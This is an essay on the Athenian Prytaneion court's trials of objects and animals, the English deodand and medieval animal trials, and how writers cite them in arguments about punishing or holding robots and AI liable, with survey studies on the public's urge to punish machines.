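# Athenian trials of objects at the Prytaneion as a precedent for holding robots and AI liable

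## What the court at the Prytaneion did

The court at the Prytaneion in ancient Athens heard homicide cases in which the accused was an unknown killer, a lifeless object or an animal. Writers who ask whether a court could punish a robot or an AI system, or hold it liable for harm, cite this court as an early example of putting things on trial.

The Prytaneion was the building that held the city's common hearth. In *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things*, Walter Hyde (1916) likens it to a town hall and says the Athenians kept a perpetual fire there, displayed the laws of Solon, and entertained ambassadors and athletes at public expense. The court met nearby. It was one of five Athenian homicide courts, and the kind of killing determined which court heard a case.

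The *Athenian Constitution*, a treatise of the later fourth century BC by Aristotle or possibly one of his pupils, describes how Athens divided homicide and related cases among five courts. The council of the Areopagus tried deliberate killing and wounding, poisoning and arson. The Palladium tried unintentional killings and the killing of a slave, a resident alien or a foreigner. The Delphinium tried men who admitted killing but pleaded that the law allowed it, for instance because they had caught an adulterer in the act. At Phreatto, on the coast, a man already in exile for one homicide answered a further charge from a boat near the shore. The Prytaneion tried cases in which the prosecutor could not name the killer or the killer was not human.

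The king-archon, a yearly magistrate who had inherited the religious duties of the city's early kings, was in charge of homicide cases. He also oversaw the ancestral sacrifices, took indictments for impiety and ordered suspected killers to keep away from sacred rites. At the Palladium, the Delphinium and Phreatto, he introduced the case and a panel called the ephetai decided it. When the accused was an object or an animal, he and the four tribal kings judged the case. The tribal kings were the heads of the tribes to which Athenians had belonged before the reforms of the late sixth century BC. They had long since lost their political power, and Hyde infers from their presence that the court was very old.

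Homicide trials took place in the open air. Hyde explains this by pollution (*miasma*), the religious stain that Greeks believed a killing left on the killer and the community until someone removed it. A judge who sat under the same roof as a killer risked becoming polluted too.

### What each ancient text attests

No ancient writer on Athenian law describes all the steps of a procedure in which the Athenians accused an object or animal, tried it, condemned it and threw it out of the country. That account combines details from writers up to five centuries apart.

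Aristotle describes the court in two sentences. If nobody knows who the killer is, the writ is against "the doer of the deed". The king and the tribal kings also hear the cases against inanimate objects and animals. He does not name the Prytaneion here or say what happened to an object or animal after a conviction. Of the writers usually cited for the court's actual practice, only Aristotle mentions animals. Raphael Sealey's eleven-page article *Aristotle, Athenaion Politeia 57.4* (2006) discusses the passage and the trials it describes.

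The most exact account of when an object went on trial comes from a political speech of 352 BC, Demosthenes' *Against Aristocrates* (translated 1935). Demosthenes was attacking a decree to protect Charidemus, a mercenary commander, which made anyone who killed him liable to seizure without a hearing. He went through all five homicide courts to show that the decree overrode every one. At the Prytaneion, he told the jury, the case arises when a stone or a piece of wood or iron has struck a man, and someone has the object but does not know who threw it. That person then takes proceedings against the object. In this version, there was a human killer, but nobody could identify him, so the object was tried instead.

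Demosthenes cited the court to argue that if the Athenians thought it wrong to refuse a trial even to "a lifeless and senseless thing", it was far worse to refuse one to a human being who might be innocent. He therefore had good reason to stress that the object got a proper trial. He does not mention animals or any penalty.

Demosthenes' rival Aeschines mentioned the expulsion of objects in a speech of 330 BC, collected in *The Speeches of Aeschines*. He was opposing a proposal to award Demosthenes a crown. He reminded the jurors that when sticks, stones or iron fall on someone and kill him, "we cast them beyond the borders", and that when a man kills himself, the Athenians bury the hand that did it apart from the body. He argued that it would therefore be outrageous to honour the politician who had sent Athenian soldiers to their deaths. The passage is evidence only that the Athenians expelled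 objects. Aeschines doesn't mention a court, a trial or animals, and he describes objects that fall, not objects thrown by an unknown person.

The remaining evidence dates from the second century AD. In his traveller's account, *Description of Greece* (translated 1918), Pausanias describes the Prytaneion as the court where the Athenians "try iron and all similar inanimate things". In a later book of the same work, he credits Draco, the Athenian lawgiver of the seventh century BC, with a law that banished lifeless things if they fell and killed a man. Francis Rous's *Archaeologiae Atticae*, a seventeenth-century English handbook, paraphrases the lexicographer Pollux as saying that the tribal kings had charge of this court and had to see the guilty object cast out of Athenian territory. Aristotle also says that the tribal kings judge objects and animals, but he does not place them at the Prytaneion,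 as Pollux does.

| Source | Names the Prytaneion | Unknown killers | Objects | Animals | Expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | No, only the judges | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demosthenes | Yes | Only as the thrower of an object | Yes | No | No |
| Aeschines | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pausanias, on the courts | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pausanias, on Draco's law | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
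| Pollux | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No row of the table includes both animals and expulsion. Modern writers often miss this. Hyde writes that the Athenians cast guilty animals as well as guilty things beyond the border, but the passages he cites, in Aeschines, Pollux and Pausanias, concern only things. F. S. Naiden, in a chapter of Olyan and Rosenblum's *Animals and the Law in Antiquity* (2021), writes that Demosthenes described animals on trial as having no share of reason, but Demosthenes was talking about stones and iron.

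The rule that an animal that kills someone must be killed and expelled comes from Plato's *Laws*, in which he drafts a legal code for an imagined city. Unless the death happened in a contest at the public games, the dead person's relatives are to prosecute the animal before magistrates they choose. If the magistrates convict, they must kill the animal and put its body beyond the borders. If a lifeless thing kills someone, the nearest relative clears himself and his family of guilt by appointing the nearest neighbour as judge, and then casts the thing out. Plato exempts thunderbolts and other missiles from the gods. He also covers deaths in which a person falls onto the object, which no other Athenian source mentions.

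Hyde thinks Plato took these rules largely from existing Athenian law, and Naiden holds that the Athenian rules were the same apart from the judges. This is reasonable for objects, because Aeschines independently confirms that the Athenians expelled them. For animals, the evidence shows only that the Athenians tried them. They may well have killed convicted animals and thrown out the carcasses, as Plato prescribes, but the only source that describes this is Plato's own set of proposed laws.

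### The axe that killed the ox

Pausanias traces the court back to a ritual. Every midsummer, at a festival of Zeus on the Acropolis, the Athenians laid grain or cakes on the altar and drove oxen towards it. When one of the oxen ate the offering, a religious official killed it with an axe, dropped the axe and ran. The rite was called the Bouphonia, or ox-slaying, and it seemed criminal because the Athenians pronounced a curse each year on anyone who killed a plough ox.

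According to Pausanias, the first ox-slayer killed an ox with an axe in the reign of the legendary king Erechtheus, then fled into exile. The Athenians immediately tried the axe and acquitted it, and they still repeated the trial every year in Pausanias' own time. He believes this was the origin of the Prytaneion court, but he doesn't present it as established history.

The philosopher Porphyry, writing a century later, gives a different weapon and verdict. In his account, everyone who took part in the killing passes the blame along. The women who carried the water accuse the men who sharpened the blades, who accuse the man who handed over the axe. He accuses the man who cut the ox's throat, who accuses the knife. The participants find the knife guilty and throw it into the sea.

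Some scholars have tried to reconcile Pausanias with Porphyry by translating Pausanias' verb as "expelled" instead of "acquitted". Dimitri Nakassis (2011), in *Athens, Kylon, and the Dipolieia*, rejects this translation. In a legal context the verb means "acquit", and Pausanias uses it that way one sentence earlier, about Theseus. The two accounts therefore disagree, and a writer who cites the Bouphonia as the condemnation of an object is following Porphyry.

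The ritual is a poor guide to how the court worked. The victim was an ox, everybody had watched the killer strike the blow, and the Athenians repeated the ritual every year, none of which fits the situation Demosthenes describes. Hyde regards the historical link between the festival and the court as unproven. The rite does show people moving guilt from themselves onto a tool. Nakassis compares it with the story of Kylon, who tried to seize power in Athens in the seventh century BC. Athenian officials killed his followers after they had sought the gods' protection, and a later trial laid the guilt on a single family. The city exiled the family's living members and dug up and threw out their ancestors' bones. In both stories the community had a hand in the killing, and a trial fixed the blame on one part of it.

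### No recorded case

Apart from the yearly trial of the axe, no ancient source records a trial of an object or an animal at the Prytaneion. Hyde searched Greek literature and inscriptions for an animal case and found none, which he thought strange because the jurisdiction seemed so certain. Naiden reported the same gap a century later. There is slightly more evidence for unknown killers. A speech that survives under Demosthenes' name records advice to a man to accuse "those who have done and slain" in his proclamation, without naming anyone, but no trial followed.

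The best-known story of an object on trial comes from Thasos, an island in the northern Aegean. After the champion boxer Theagenes died, an old enemy flogged his bronze statue every night, until one night it fell and killed the man. The man's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians dropped it into the sea, "adopting the principle of Draco", as Pausanias writes. Then their crops failed, and the oracle at Delphi told them to take back their exiles. They recalled the human exiles, but this did not help, and the priestess reminded them of Theagenes. Fishermen caught the statue in a net, and the Thasians put it back and sacrificed to it as to a god.

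Pausanias recorded this story some six hundred years after Theagenes' victories, and it resembles a legend about how a cult began. Although the case is not Athenian, it is decent evidence that Greeks could imagine prosecuting a statue and associated the idea with Athens. In the story, expelling the statue brought the prosecutors the kind of disaster that expulsion was supposed to prevent.

In a second story, from Olympia, a boy cracked his head on the underside of a bronze ox and died. In Hyde's account, the local people considered removing the ox for trial until the oracle told them to leave it alone and purify it. Naiden rejects an editor's addition to the damaged Greek text and thinks they had already tried and condemned the ox. In both readings, the oracle prescribed the purifications that Greeks performed after an involuntary homicide.

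There is better evidence of Athenians arguing about blame for an accident. The Second Tetralogy of Antiphon is a set of model speeches from the fifth century BC about an imaginary case. A youth practising with the javelin in a gymnasium hits and kills a boy, and the boy's father charges him with unintentional homicide. The defence replies that the youth threw where he was supposed to, while the boy ran into the javelin's path and so caused his own death. Hyde adds the javelin as a third candidate for blame, though nobody in the speeches accuses it. He infers from the system of courts that the case would have gone to the Palladium if either person was at fault and to the Prytaneion if the javelin was.

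Plutarch's life of Pericles, written around AD 100, describes a debate about whether a javelin could be to blame for a death. An athlete had accidentally killed a man named Epitimus with a javelin, and Pericles reportedly spent a whole day with the philosopher Protagoras debating whether the javelin, the thrower or the organisers of the games were responsible "in the strictest sense". The story came from Pericles' estranged son, who told it to make his father look ridiculous. That would work only if some Athenians found the question silly, but it had practical relevance because the court at the Prytaneion tried javelins. Even with such a court in Athens, Pericles and Protagoras reportedly considered whether a person was to blame.

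### Why try a stone?

Hyde and Naiden both explain the trials chiefly by pollution. According to Naiden, a killing by an animal or object left the victim's ghost angry, and the ghost would punish the community until it isolated and expelled the killer. Hyde describes an avenging spirit and the plagues and droughts that Greeks expected to follow an unexpiated death. The expulsion fits this explanation well, since carrying a thing over the border makes more sense as a way to remove contamination than as a punishment. Aeschines' comparison with the suicide's hand also supports it.

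Pollution explains the trial less well, because the Athenians could have thrown a contaminated stone over the border without asking the king-archon and four tribal kings for a verdict. The trial is easier to understand from the position of the dead man's relatives, who were responsible for prosecuting a homicide. When the killer was unknown, they had a duty to prosecute but no defendant. A writ against "the doer of the deed", or against the stone itself, gave them something to prosecute and a way to fulfil that duty. Plato comes close to saying this when he has the nearest relative appoint a judge and thereby clear himself and his family. Douglas MacDowell, a historian of Athenian law whom Naiden cites, saw the ritual as a forerunner of the coroner's court, which establishes how a person died even when there is nobody to convict.

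The two explanations fit together, since the family's duty was itself partly religious. The idea of a formal close best explains the case Demosthenes describes and is weaker for animals. When an ox gored a man in front of witnesses, the killer was already known, so pollution has to be the main explanation.

Hyde also thought the trials must have survived from a much earlier stage of Greek religion, when people believed that objects were alive and could act. Pausanias gives him some support, remarking directly after his description of the court that lifeless things are said to have punished men justly "of their own accord". His most famous example is the sword of the Persian king Cambyses. But Pausanias wrote under the Roman Empire, long after the two fourth-century speakers who addressed Athenian juries while the court still existed. Both speakers call the objects senseless in the same sentences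 that describe what Athens did to them, and neither expected the jury to object. Hyde himself grants that by historical times the Greeks did not think things or animals morally responsible.

Naiden claims, more cautiously, that the Greeks granted animals some agency but no reason. He finds a trace of this view in Aristotle's Greek, which uses one verb for what a human killer does and another for the act of some other agent, such as an animal. But the second verb appears in the clause about the unknown killer, who could be human.

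None of the Athenian texts on these trials mentions the owner of the object or animal, or any payment to the dead man's family. Other laws covered compensation. A statute of Solon required the owner of a vicious dog to hand it over, and Plato lets the master of a slave who has damaged a neighbour's property choose between paying and giving up the slave. Naiden compares this with noxal surrender, the Roman rule that let an owner escape liability by handing over the slave or animal that had done the harm. On his reading, an animal that wounded someone was given to the victim, and one that killed someone was sent out of the country.

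The newest study, Michele Lionetti's dissertation *Processo agli oggetti, agli animali e contro ignoti, in Grecia* (2026), gives the court a larger place than any of these. Lionetti argues that scholars have neglected the court and dismissed it as merely "ancillary", and tries to restore its importance to Athenian law and religion. Drawing on recent anthropological theories that attribute agency to objects and animals, Lionetti proposes that the Greeks could impute a killing to anything with *thymos*, roughly spirit or anger. This proposal may fit an ox better than a roof beam, and Lionetti has to account for Demosthenes and Aeschines describing stones as senseless. The complaint about neglect is easier to accept, because five city officials were still responsible for these cases well into the fourth century BC, and Demosthenes could expect ordinary jurors to know what the court was for.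 It is unclear how often the court sat, because no account of a single day's business survives.

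## The English deodand and the medieval animal trials

English juries and continental courts did quite different things with a pig or a cart that had killed someone. Even so, modern writers usually discuss the Athenian court alongside the English deodand and the animal trials of medieval and early modern Europe, and many treat all three as versions of one custom.

### The deodand

A deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", was an animal or object that its owner had to forfeit, usually by paying its value, because it had caused a person's death. The coroner, a royal officer who investigated sudden deaths, started the process. Oliver Wendell Holmes (1881), in *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture in *The Common Law*, finds the rule in Bracton, the thirteenth-century writer on English law, who told the coroner to value whatever had caused the death.

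A jury of twelve decided which thing had "moved to the death" and set its value. An indictment for homicide therefore had to state the weapon's value, such as sixpence for a penknife. The owner owed the Crown that amount, and the royal almoner was supposed to spend it on charity. By the eighteenth century the Crown had granted much of this income to lords of manors.

The dead person's family had no share in the deodand. Under King Alfred's ninth-century laws, by contrast, if a tree fell and killed a man at work, his relatives got the tree and had thirty days to remove it. According to Holmes, the king took the family's place in claiming the guilty thing once he provided the court.

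Most of the detailed rules concerned movement. Walter Hyde, in *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things*, takes them from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. If a man climbed the wheel of a standing cart and fell to his death, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the cart ran over him, the owner forfeited the cart and its load, because their weight had made the wound worse. Pervukhin (2003), in *All the Lizards Stand and Say "Yes, Yes, Yes"*, describes a Hampstead case in which a cart overturned while passing a loaded wagon and threw someone under the wagon's wheels. The jury found that both vehicles, their loads and the horses had all moved to the death. But when a rider drowned at a ford, the horse was not a deodand, because the water had killed him.

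Owners forfeited their property even if they were innocent. If a killer had borrowed a man's sword, for example, the owner lost it. Blackstone suggested that the forfeiture partly punished owners for negligence, but Hyde objects that the owner was sometimes the person who had died. Blackstone also thought the money had originally paid for masses for people who died suddenly in sin. Ewald (1995), in *Comparative Jurisprudence (I)*, calls the whole discussion "remarkably incoherent" by Blackstone's usual standard. Eighteenth-century lawyers evidently could no longer explain why the rules existed.

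Scottish law did consider whether the thing was at fault. Under an old Scottish text that Holmes quotes, the king receives a wild horse that carries its rider over a cliff, but not a tame horse whose rider foolishly spurs it into deep water. Nor does he receive a mill whose wheel has killed a man, because a dead thing can commit no felony. In England, however, mill-wheels were among the most common medieval deodands, along with horses, oxen, boats, carts and cauldrons. The legal historians Pollock and Maitland, whom Ewald cites, joked that beer was often the real cause of deaths blamed on a horse or a boat.

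Juries often softened the rule by blaming a part of the object that was worth little. After railway deaths, though, they had a reason to set large deodands. The common law gave a dead passenger's family no claim for damages, so a large deodand was one of the few ways to make the railway company pay. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, killing eight passengers, and the inquest jury set a deodand of £1,000. A government inspector later cleared the company of blame, and the company had the deodand overturned on appeal.

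Parliament abolished deodands in 1846. In the same year it passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which let close relatives sue whoever had caused a death through a wrongful act or neglect. Liability now depended on fault, and the money went to the family.

The deodand had reached the American colonies by 1637, when a Maryland inquest found that a tree had "moved to the death" of a planter named John Bryant and forfeited it to the colony's proprietor. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a leased yacht after police found marijuana aboard, although its owner had known nothing about the drug. The Court described the deodand as a forerunner of civil forfeiture, in which the government brings a case against property used in a crime, but accepted that the deodand had not become part of American common law. Pervukhin notes that American courts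 have called such property "the respondent" and written that a car "facilitated criminal activity". Lawyers also bring cases directly against ships.

### Pigs before judges, weevils before bishops

Medieval secular courts tried individual domestic animals that had injured or killed someone, while church courts heard cases against whole populations of pests (Girgen, 2003, *The Historical and Contemporary Prosecution and Punishment of Animals*).

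In a secular trial, the authorities arrested the animal, a prosecutor drew up the charge, the judge appointed a defender, and witnesses gave evidence. Most of the accused were pigs, which roamed the streets and sometimes attacked small children. In 1386, at Falaise in Normandy, a sow tore the face and arms of a child, who died. The court ordered the hangman to maim her head and forelegs and then hang her. She was dressed in human clothes for the execution, and the hangman's receipt includes ten sous for a new glove.

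At Savigny in Burgundy, in 1457, a sow and her six piglets stood trial for killing a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin. The court sentenced the sow to hang by her hind feet. The piglets had been found stained with blood, but nobody could prove that they had joined in, so the court spared them and they went back to their owner. Hyde adds that their youth and their mother's bad example counted in their favour.

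These courts took the formalities seriously. At Pont-de-l'Arche in 1408, a jailer charged the same daily rate for feeding an accused pig as for feeding a man. At Schweinfurt in 1576, an executioner hanged a pig that had mauled a child without waiting for a judgment, and the town drove him out for usurping the court's authority. According to Girgen, judges were more willing to spare or confiscate a valuable animal, such as a horse or an ox. The injured party sometimes received money. In Ghent in 1578, the authorities sold the meat of an executed cow and divided the proceeds between the injured party and the city treasury, which gave its half to the poor.

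Church courts, by contrast, could not execute a swarm of weevils and mainly wanted to stop the damage. A judge would investigate the complaint, order prayers and processions, summon the pests and appoint a lawyer for them. If the pests failed to appear, he ordered them to leave, often within six days, and the church could then pronounce a solemn curse on any that stayed.

In 1522 the lawyer Barthélemy Chassenée defended the rats of Autun, which farmers accused of eating the barley. He argued that a single summons could not reach rats spread across many villages, then that they needed more time to travel, and finally that they could not come safely while the plaintiffs' cats were loose. At Saint-Julien, in a case against weevils that began in 1545 and resumed in 1587, the villagers offered the insects their own piece of land. The weevils' lawyer rejected it as barren, but the outcome is unknown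 because rats or insects destroyed the last page of the record.

Sykes (2011) points out in *Human Drama, Animal Trials* that most of what English-speaking scholars know about these trials comes from Edward P. Evans's *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906). Evans listed 191 cases between 824 and 1906, counting church curses together with executions. Hyde counted 149 of them in the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries, but Sykes warns that this peak may only reflect when more records survived. The concentration of cases in France and its neighbours may likewise reflect where researchers looked. Courts also burned the files of many bestiality trials to erase the memory of the crime.

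Some details of even the famous cases are uncertain. Ewald writes that the rats of Autun won by default, whereas Hyde says that the court gave judgment by default but doesn't name the winner. Hyde also infers from a line in *The Merchant of Venice* about a hanged wolf that animal trials were common in Elizabethan England, though Evans had found only two English cases.

### One accident under four laws

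Roman law did not put animals on trial. Instead, an owner could hand over the animal that did the harm or pay for the damage. This choice, called noxal surrender, dates back to the Twelve Tables, a code of about 451 BC, and also applied to harm done by slaves and children. The victim sued whoever owned the animal at the time of the lawsuit, even if someone else had owned it when it did the harm. If a wild animal escaped, its owner stopped being liable because he no longer owned it. Later Roman law made careless owners personally liable, for example when an overloaded mule threw its load onto a passer-by.

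Suppose a horse bolts with a loaded cart and crushes a man, and nobody can find a driver to blame. In Athens, the man's relatives could bring the horse or the cart before the king-archon and the tribal kings. An English coroner's jury would value the horse, the cart and the load, since all three were moving, and the owner would pay the total. A French secular court would try the horse and ignore the cart. In Rome, the claim would also concern only the horse. Holmes notes that when an ox-drawn wagon ran over a man, the owner surrendered the ox and kept the wagon.

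| | Athens | England | French secular court | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | The horse or the cart | None; a jury holds an inquest | The horse | The horse's current owner |
| Does fault matter? | No source mentions the owner's fault | No | The owner's does not; the court weighs the horse's part in the death | Not under the early rule; later, a careless owner is personally liable |
| What happens to the thing? | The city expels a guilty cart; Plato would have a guilty horse killed and expelled | The owner usually pays its value | The hangman kills the horse, or the court confiscates it | The owner hands over the horse or pays |
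| Who bears the loss? | The owner | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| What does the family get? | A verdict; no recorded payment | Nothing | Usually only the sentence | The horse or money |

The owner loses something under all four laws, but only Roman law regularly gives anything of value to the victim's side. The deodand is also a poor example of putting a thing on trial. The jury decided what had caused the death, but the object had no defender and received no sentence, and its owner usually had to pay.

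### Revenge, order or a lost way of thinking

Holmes traced all these rules to revenge. He argued that people first wanted to hurt whatever had hurt them, much as a civilised man may kick a door that has pinched his finger. The law let them have the offending slave or animal, and the owner could buy off their vengeance. Over time, payment became normal and the original motive disappeared. Lawyers then invented sensible reasons for the rules that remained, and the rules changed to fit those reasons.

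Holmes's best evidence is the Roman rule that when an animal that had done harm changed owners, liability passed to the new owner. If the Romans had wanted to punish carelessness, they would have sued whoever was in charge of the animal when it did the harm. His theory works less well for lifeless things, so he adds that early peoples imagined them as alive. He also concedes that the Athenian procedure had another aim, expiation. The legal historian Geoffrey MacCormack, whom Girgen cites, reads the surrender of an animal to the dead person's family as compensation. An ox could provide either revenge or compensation, since the family could kill it or put it to work.

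Girgen finds revenge in the animal trials too, most clearly at Falaise, where the sow was given the same injuries as the child. She thinks the trials also met a need for order. According to Genesis, God gave humans dominion over animals, so a pig that killed a child had overturned the order of creation, and a public execution restored it. She rejects the idea that lords held the trials to make money, because executing a pig cost as much as executing a man. Her explanation fits the trials of killer pigs better than those of pests. Revenge does not easily explain a 1519 case at Stelvio, in the Alps, where the court ordered the local moles to leave but gave the pregnant and infant ones a safe-conduct and fourteen extra days.

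Paul Schiff Berman's article *Rats, Pigs, and Statues on Trial* (1994) concentrates on what the trial did for the community. A pig had killed a baby for no reason that anyone could understand. By treating the death as a crime, the court placed it "within the rational discourse of the trial" (quoted in Girgen) and gave people a shared story about what had happened. This accounts for the expense and formality of the trial, which a desire to get rid of a dangerous pig does not. It also fits the Athenian trials of objects, which gave a death a formal close. However, the evidence is indirect, because sentences and hangmen's receipts record what a court did and paid but little about how the villagers felt afterwards.

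Ewald doubts that modern readers understand the trials at all. He asks why each of the traditional explanations would call for a trial. The medieval canon lawyer Gratian wrote that people killed such animals so that everyone could forget the hateful act, but a public hanging seems unlikely to help people forget. Leibniz suggested that killing animals might deter other animals, which would justify displaying a dead wolf but not appointing a lawyer for it.

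Ewald discusses Chassenée, who in 1531 published a treatise on the excommunication of insects. Chassenée regarded animals as fellow creatures of God and insisted that they receive proper notice and a hearing. He explained that when the church cursed animals, its target was Satan, who was using them. In 1540, when Chassenée was president of the high court of Provence, a colleague pleading for some villagers accused of heresy reminded him of the rats. Chassenée obtained a royal decree granting the villagers a hearing, but he died the next year and they were killed, apparently without one.

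This is a convincing picture of a learned man who reasoned carefully from beliefs that few lawyers now hold. But it comes from a church lawyer writing about pests, and no comparable treatise explains the hanging of the sow at Falaise. Ewald admits that he still does not understand the punishment. He also warns against "drawing too quick analogies between the Athenians, the English, and the French". On his reading, the Athenians were removing an impurity, the deodand may have begun as a way to pay for prayers, and the animal trials were meant, at least partly, to punish.

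### How three practices became one story

Later writers mostly found the Athenian trials, the animal trials and the deodand already grouped together. Holmes quoted Aeschines on the expulsion of sticks and stones a few pages before discussing King Alfred's tree and the deodand, to show a single development from vengeance to modern liability. Evans thought the punishment of animals and objects showed a "childish disposition" common to children and early peoples. Hyde, who acknowledged a large debt to Evans, began with the Prytaneion, moved on to the animal trials and finished with the deodand, which he called almost the last trace of the principle by which Athens had tried stones. Berman named rats, pigs and statues together in one title.

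None of them shows that one practice grew out of another. Hyde derived the deodand from Jewish and Anglo-Saxon law, and he saw a "fundamental difference" between the ceremonial trials of antiquity and the "tragically real" ones of the Middle Ages. The medieval courts had a closer authority in the rule in Exodus that an ox that gores someone to death must be stoned. Even so, Girgen begins her history of the secular trials by suggesting that the first ones may have taken place at the Prytaneion. That would put them more than 1,500 years before the earliest French case she cites, the execution of a pig at Fontenay-aux-Roses in 1266.

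## Whether punishing a machine would serve its victims

In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that lowered almost 40 per cent of A-level grades. In response, William Holmes, a languages student, wrote *Why the law should treat algorithms like murderous Greek statues* for the website Legal Cheek. He described the Prytaneion as a special court for objects that had killed people, and suggested bringing back the deodand for algorithms. He expected a public trial of a computer to give people a ceremonial sense of justice. He also expected compensation charged to a "guilty" computer to show them that the law held someone or something accountable.

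William Holmes's main example is the statue of Theagenes, and he changes the story. In his version several rivals tear the statue down, it kills one of them, and lawyers persuade a jury to convict it under Draco's code. Pausanias describes a single enemy and a trial on Thasos, not in Athens. Holmes also leaves out the famine that followed. He cites the Supreme Court's mention of the deodand in a 1974 case as evidence that it still exists in the United States, but the Court accepted in that case that the deodand had never become part of American common law.

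The exam scandal is also an odd case to compare with the trials at the Prytaneion. By his own account, those trials dealt with deaths for which nobody could find a guilty human, whereas Ofqual was an identifiable public body that had chosen to use the algorithm.

Writing about AI rarely cites the Prytaneion explicitly, and most authors draw on the later practices. *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) cites deodands and animal trials. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) mentions "archaic prosecutions of inanimate objects" and refers the reader to works on the deodand. *Governing "Things"* (Wilson, 2024) discusses the goring ox of Exodus, the deodand and a French pig hanged in 1494. *The art of losing*, a criminal lawyer's essay in the European Review of Books, moves from the sow of Falaise to an elephant hanged in Tennessee in 1916, and then to robots.

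*Judging the Goring Ox* (Goodwin and Benforado, 2014) cites the "Prytaneum" as an early example of people punishing animals, although there is less ancient evidence for the court's trials of animals than for any other part of its work.

### Mulligan's case for revenge

Mulligan, a law professor, starts with a pedestrian injured by a careless driver. Suppose a public fund quickly pays for everything the pedestrian has lost, and the driver never hears about the accident again. The pedestrian has been fully compensated but may still feel that something is missing. Mulligan's term for it is satisfaction, which victims have when their standing has been restored and other people can see that it has.

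Victims can get satisfaction from revenge, but also in gentler ways. Many people who sue say they mainly wanted an apology. Courts also award token sums when a victim wants a public finding more than money, as when the singer Taylor Swift won $1 in 2017 from a man who had groped her.

Mulligan then imagines a gardening robot that learns from experience. Instead of pruning the bushes at an apartment building, it starts breaking ground-floor windows, and its programmers cannot explain why. The windows would be intact if nobody had built the robot, so its makers caused the damage in a weak sense, as did thousands of other people and events. Lawyers look for a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm to carry legal responsibility. No other robot of the same model has behaved this way, so the makers could hardly have foreseen it. This robot must also have had unusual experiences between leaving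 the factory and breaking the first window. Mulligan concludes that the robot is the proximate cause.

The law can still make the manufacturer or an insurer pay for the glass. But Mulligan argues that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. If the tenant is angry with the robot, that anger may remain after the manufacturer pays.

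Mulligan would prefer to give the robot to the victim. An authority would publicly recognise what the robot had done and hand it over, and the victim could put it to work or smash it with a baseball bat. She calls this noxal surrender and places it in the early Middle Ages, although the rule was originally Roman. If the robot were unique or very expensive, an engineer might instead inspect its code or erase its memory so that it had to relearn its job. She thinks victims would be less satisfied if the owner paid the robot's value, as owners usually did with deodands.

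She does not think a robot has to be morally guilty to be punished. Either it is as blameworthy as a human being and deserves the same treatment, or it is like a rock and deserves nothing good or bad. Either way, its moral status gives no one a reason to spare it. She sets aside machines advanced enough to have rights.

The argument about causation is weaker than it looks. A company that sells thousands of learning robots may not know which one will go wrong, or how, but it can expect that some will. Mulligan also accepts that when many devices make the same mistake, people will reasonably blame the developer. This concession applies to most harm from chatbots, since a company typically runs the same model for a huge number of users. Her argument is strongest for a machine with a history of its own, such as a household robot that has spent two years in one garden.

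Her psychological evidence is mixed too. One experiment she cites found that revenge satisfied people when the wrongdoer both suffered and understood why. A robot may be unable to show this understanding convincingly, so she proposes that a public authority recognise the wrong instead. This may work, but the experiment did not test it. Another study she cites found that revenge can keep people upset longer by keeping them thinking about the person they punished.

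The court at the Prytaneion would have suited her theory better than the deodand does, because the court gave the victim's family a verdict but, as far as the sources show, no money.

### Sharks, robots and the wish to punish

Mulligan's argument depends on people wanting to punish machines and on victims feeling better afterwards. There is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

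Goodwin and Benforado studied the punishment of animals because people have too many possible motives for punishing other people. Someone might support a long prison sentence because they believe the criminal deserves it or because they hope it will frighten others. Hardly anyone thinks that killing one shark will frighten other sharks. When the researchers asked 204 people whether it would, the average agreement was 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 9.

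In one study, 253 American adults read about attacks by a shark, a bull, a pit bull and a human bomber. The victim was a ten-year-old girl, a homeless man or a German shepherd, or the attack damaged only property. People were more willing to have the attacker killed when they saw the loss as greater, whether the attacker was an animal or the bomber. This remained true after the researchers controlled for how dangerous each attacker seemed.

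Three further studies concerned only sharks. In two, the authorities killed either the shark that had attacked someone or an almost identical one that had not. In the third, the shark was always the attacker, but the victim varied.

| What participants rated, on a nine-point scale | Participants | Higher average | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the shark deserved to die | 153 students | Guilty shark: 3.64 | Innocent shark: 1.70 |
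| How far killing it made amends | The same students | Guilty shark: 2.41 | Innocent shark: 1.42 |
| How painful its death should be | 407 adults | Guilty shark: 2.75 | Innocent shark: 1.74 |
| How painful its death should be | 500 adults | Had killed a girl: 2.89 | Had killed a child abuser: 2.08 |

The pain ratings are the clearest sign of retribution, since the shark was going to die anyway and hurting it would make nobody safer. The differences between the two groups also corresponded to how strongly people wanted to avenge the victim rather than how dangerous they thought the shark was.

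However, every average in the table is below the midpoint of the scale. Goodwin and Benforado call the feeling "fairly widespread, but possibly low-level". The second row matters most for Mulligan because it comes closest to measuring satisfaction. Participants thought that killing the guilty shark made better amends than killing the innocent one, but still made little. They were reading about strangers, and a bereaved parent might answer very differently.

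Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,315 US residents online for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Each participant read a short story, set in medicine or war, in which an AI program, a robot or a human being caused harm. The agent in the story was either fully autonomous or working under human supervision.

Participants rated how much they wanted to punish the agent on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.42 for AI programs and robots and 2.41 for humans. Participants also saw the machines as only slightly aware of what they were doing, with an average rating of 0.54.

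The people who judged machines first rated whether punishing one would work, on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, they doubted that it would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They were more hopeful that the machine could learn from its mistakes (+0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine. Most still chose to punish the machine. Lima and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller sample of 244 people chosen to resemble the US population.

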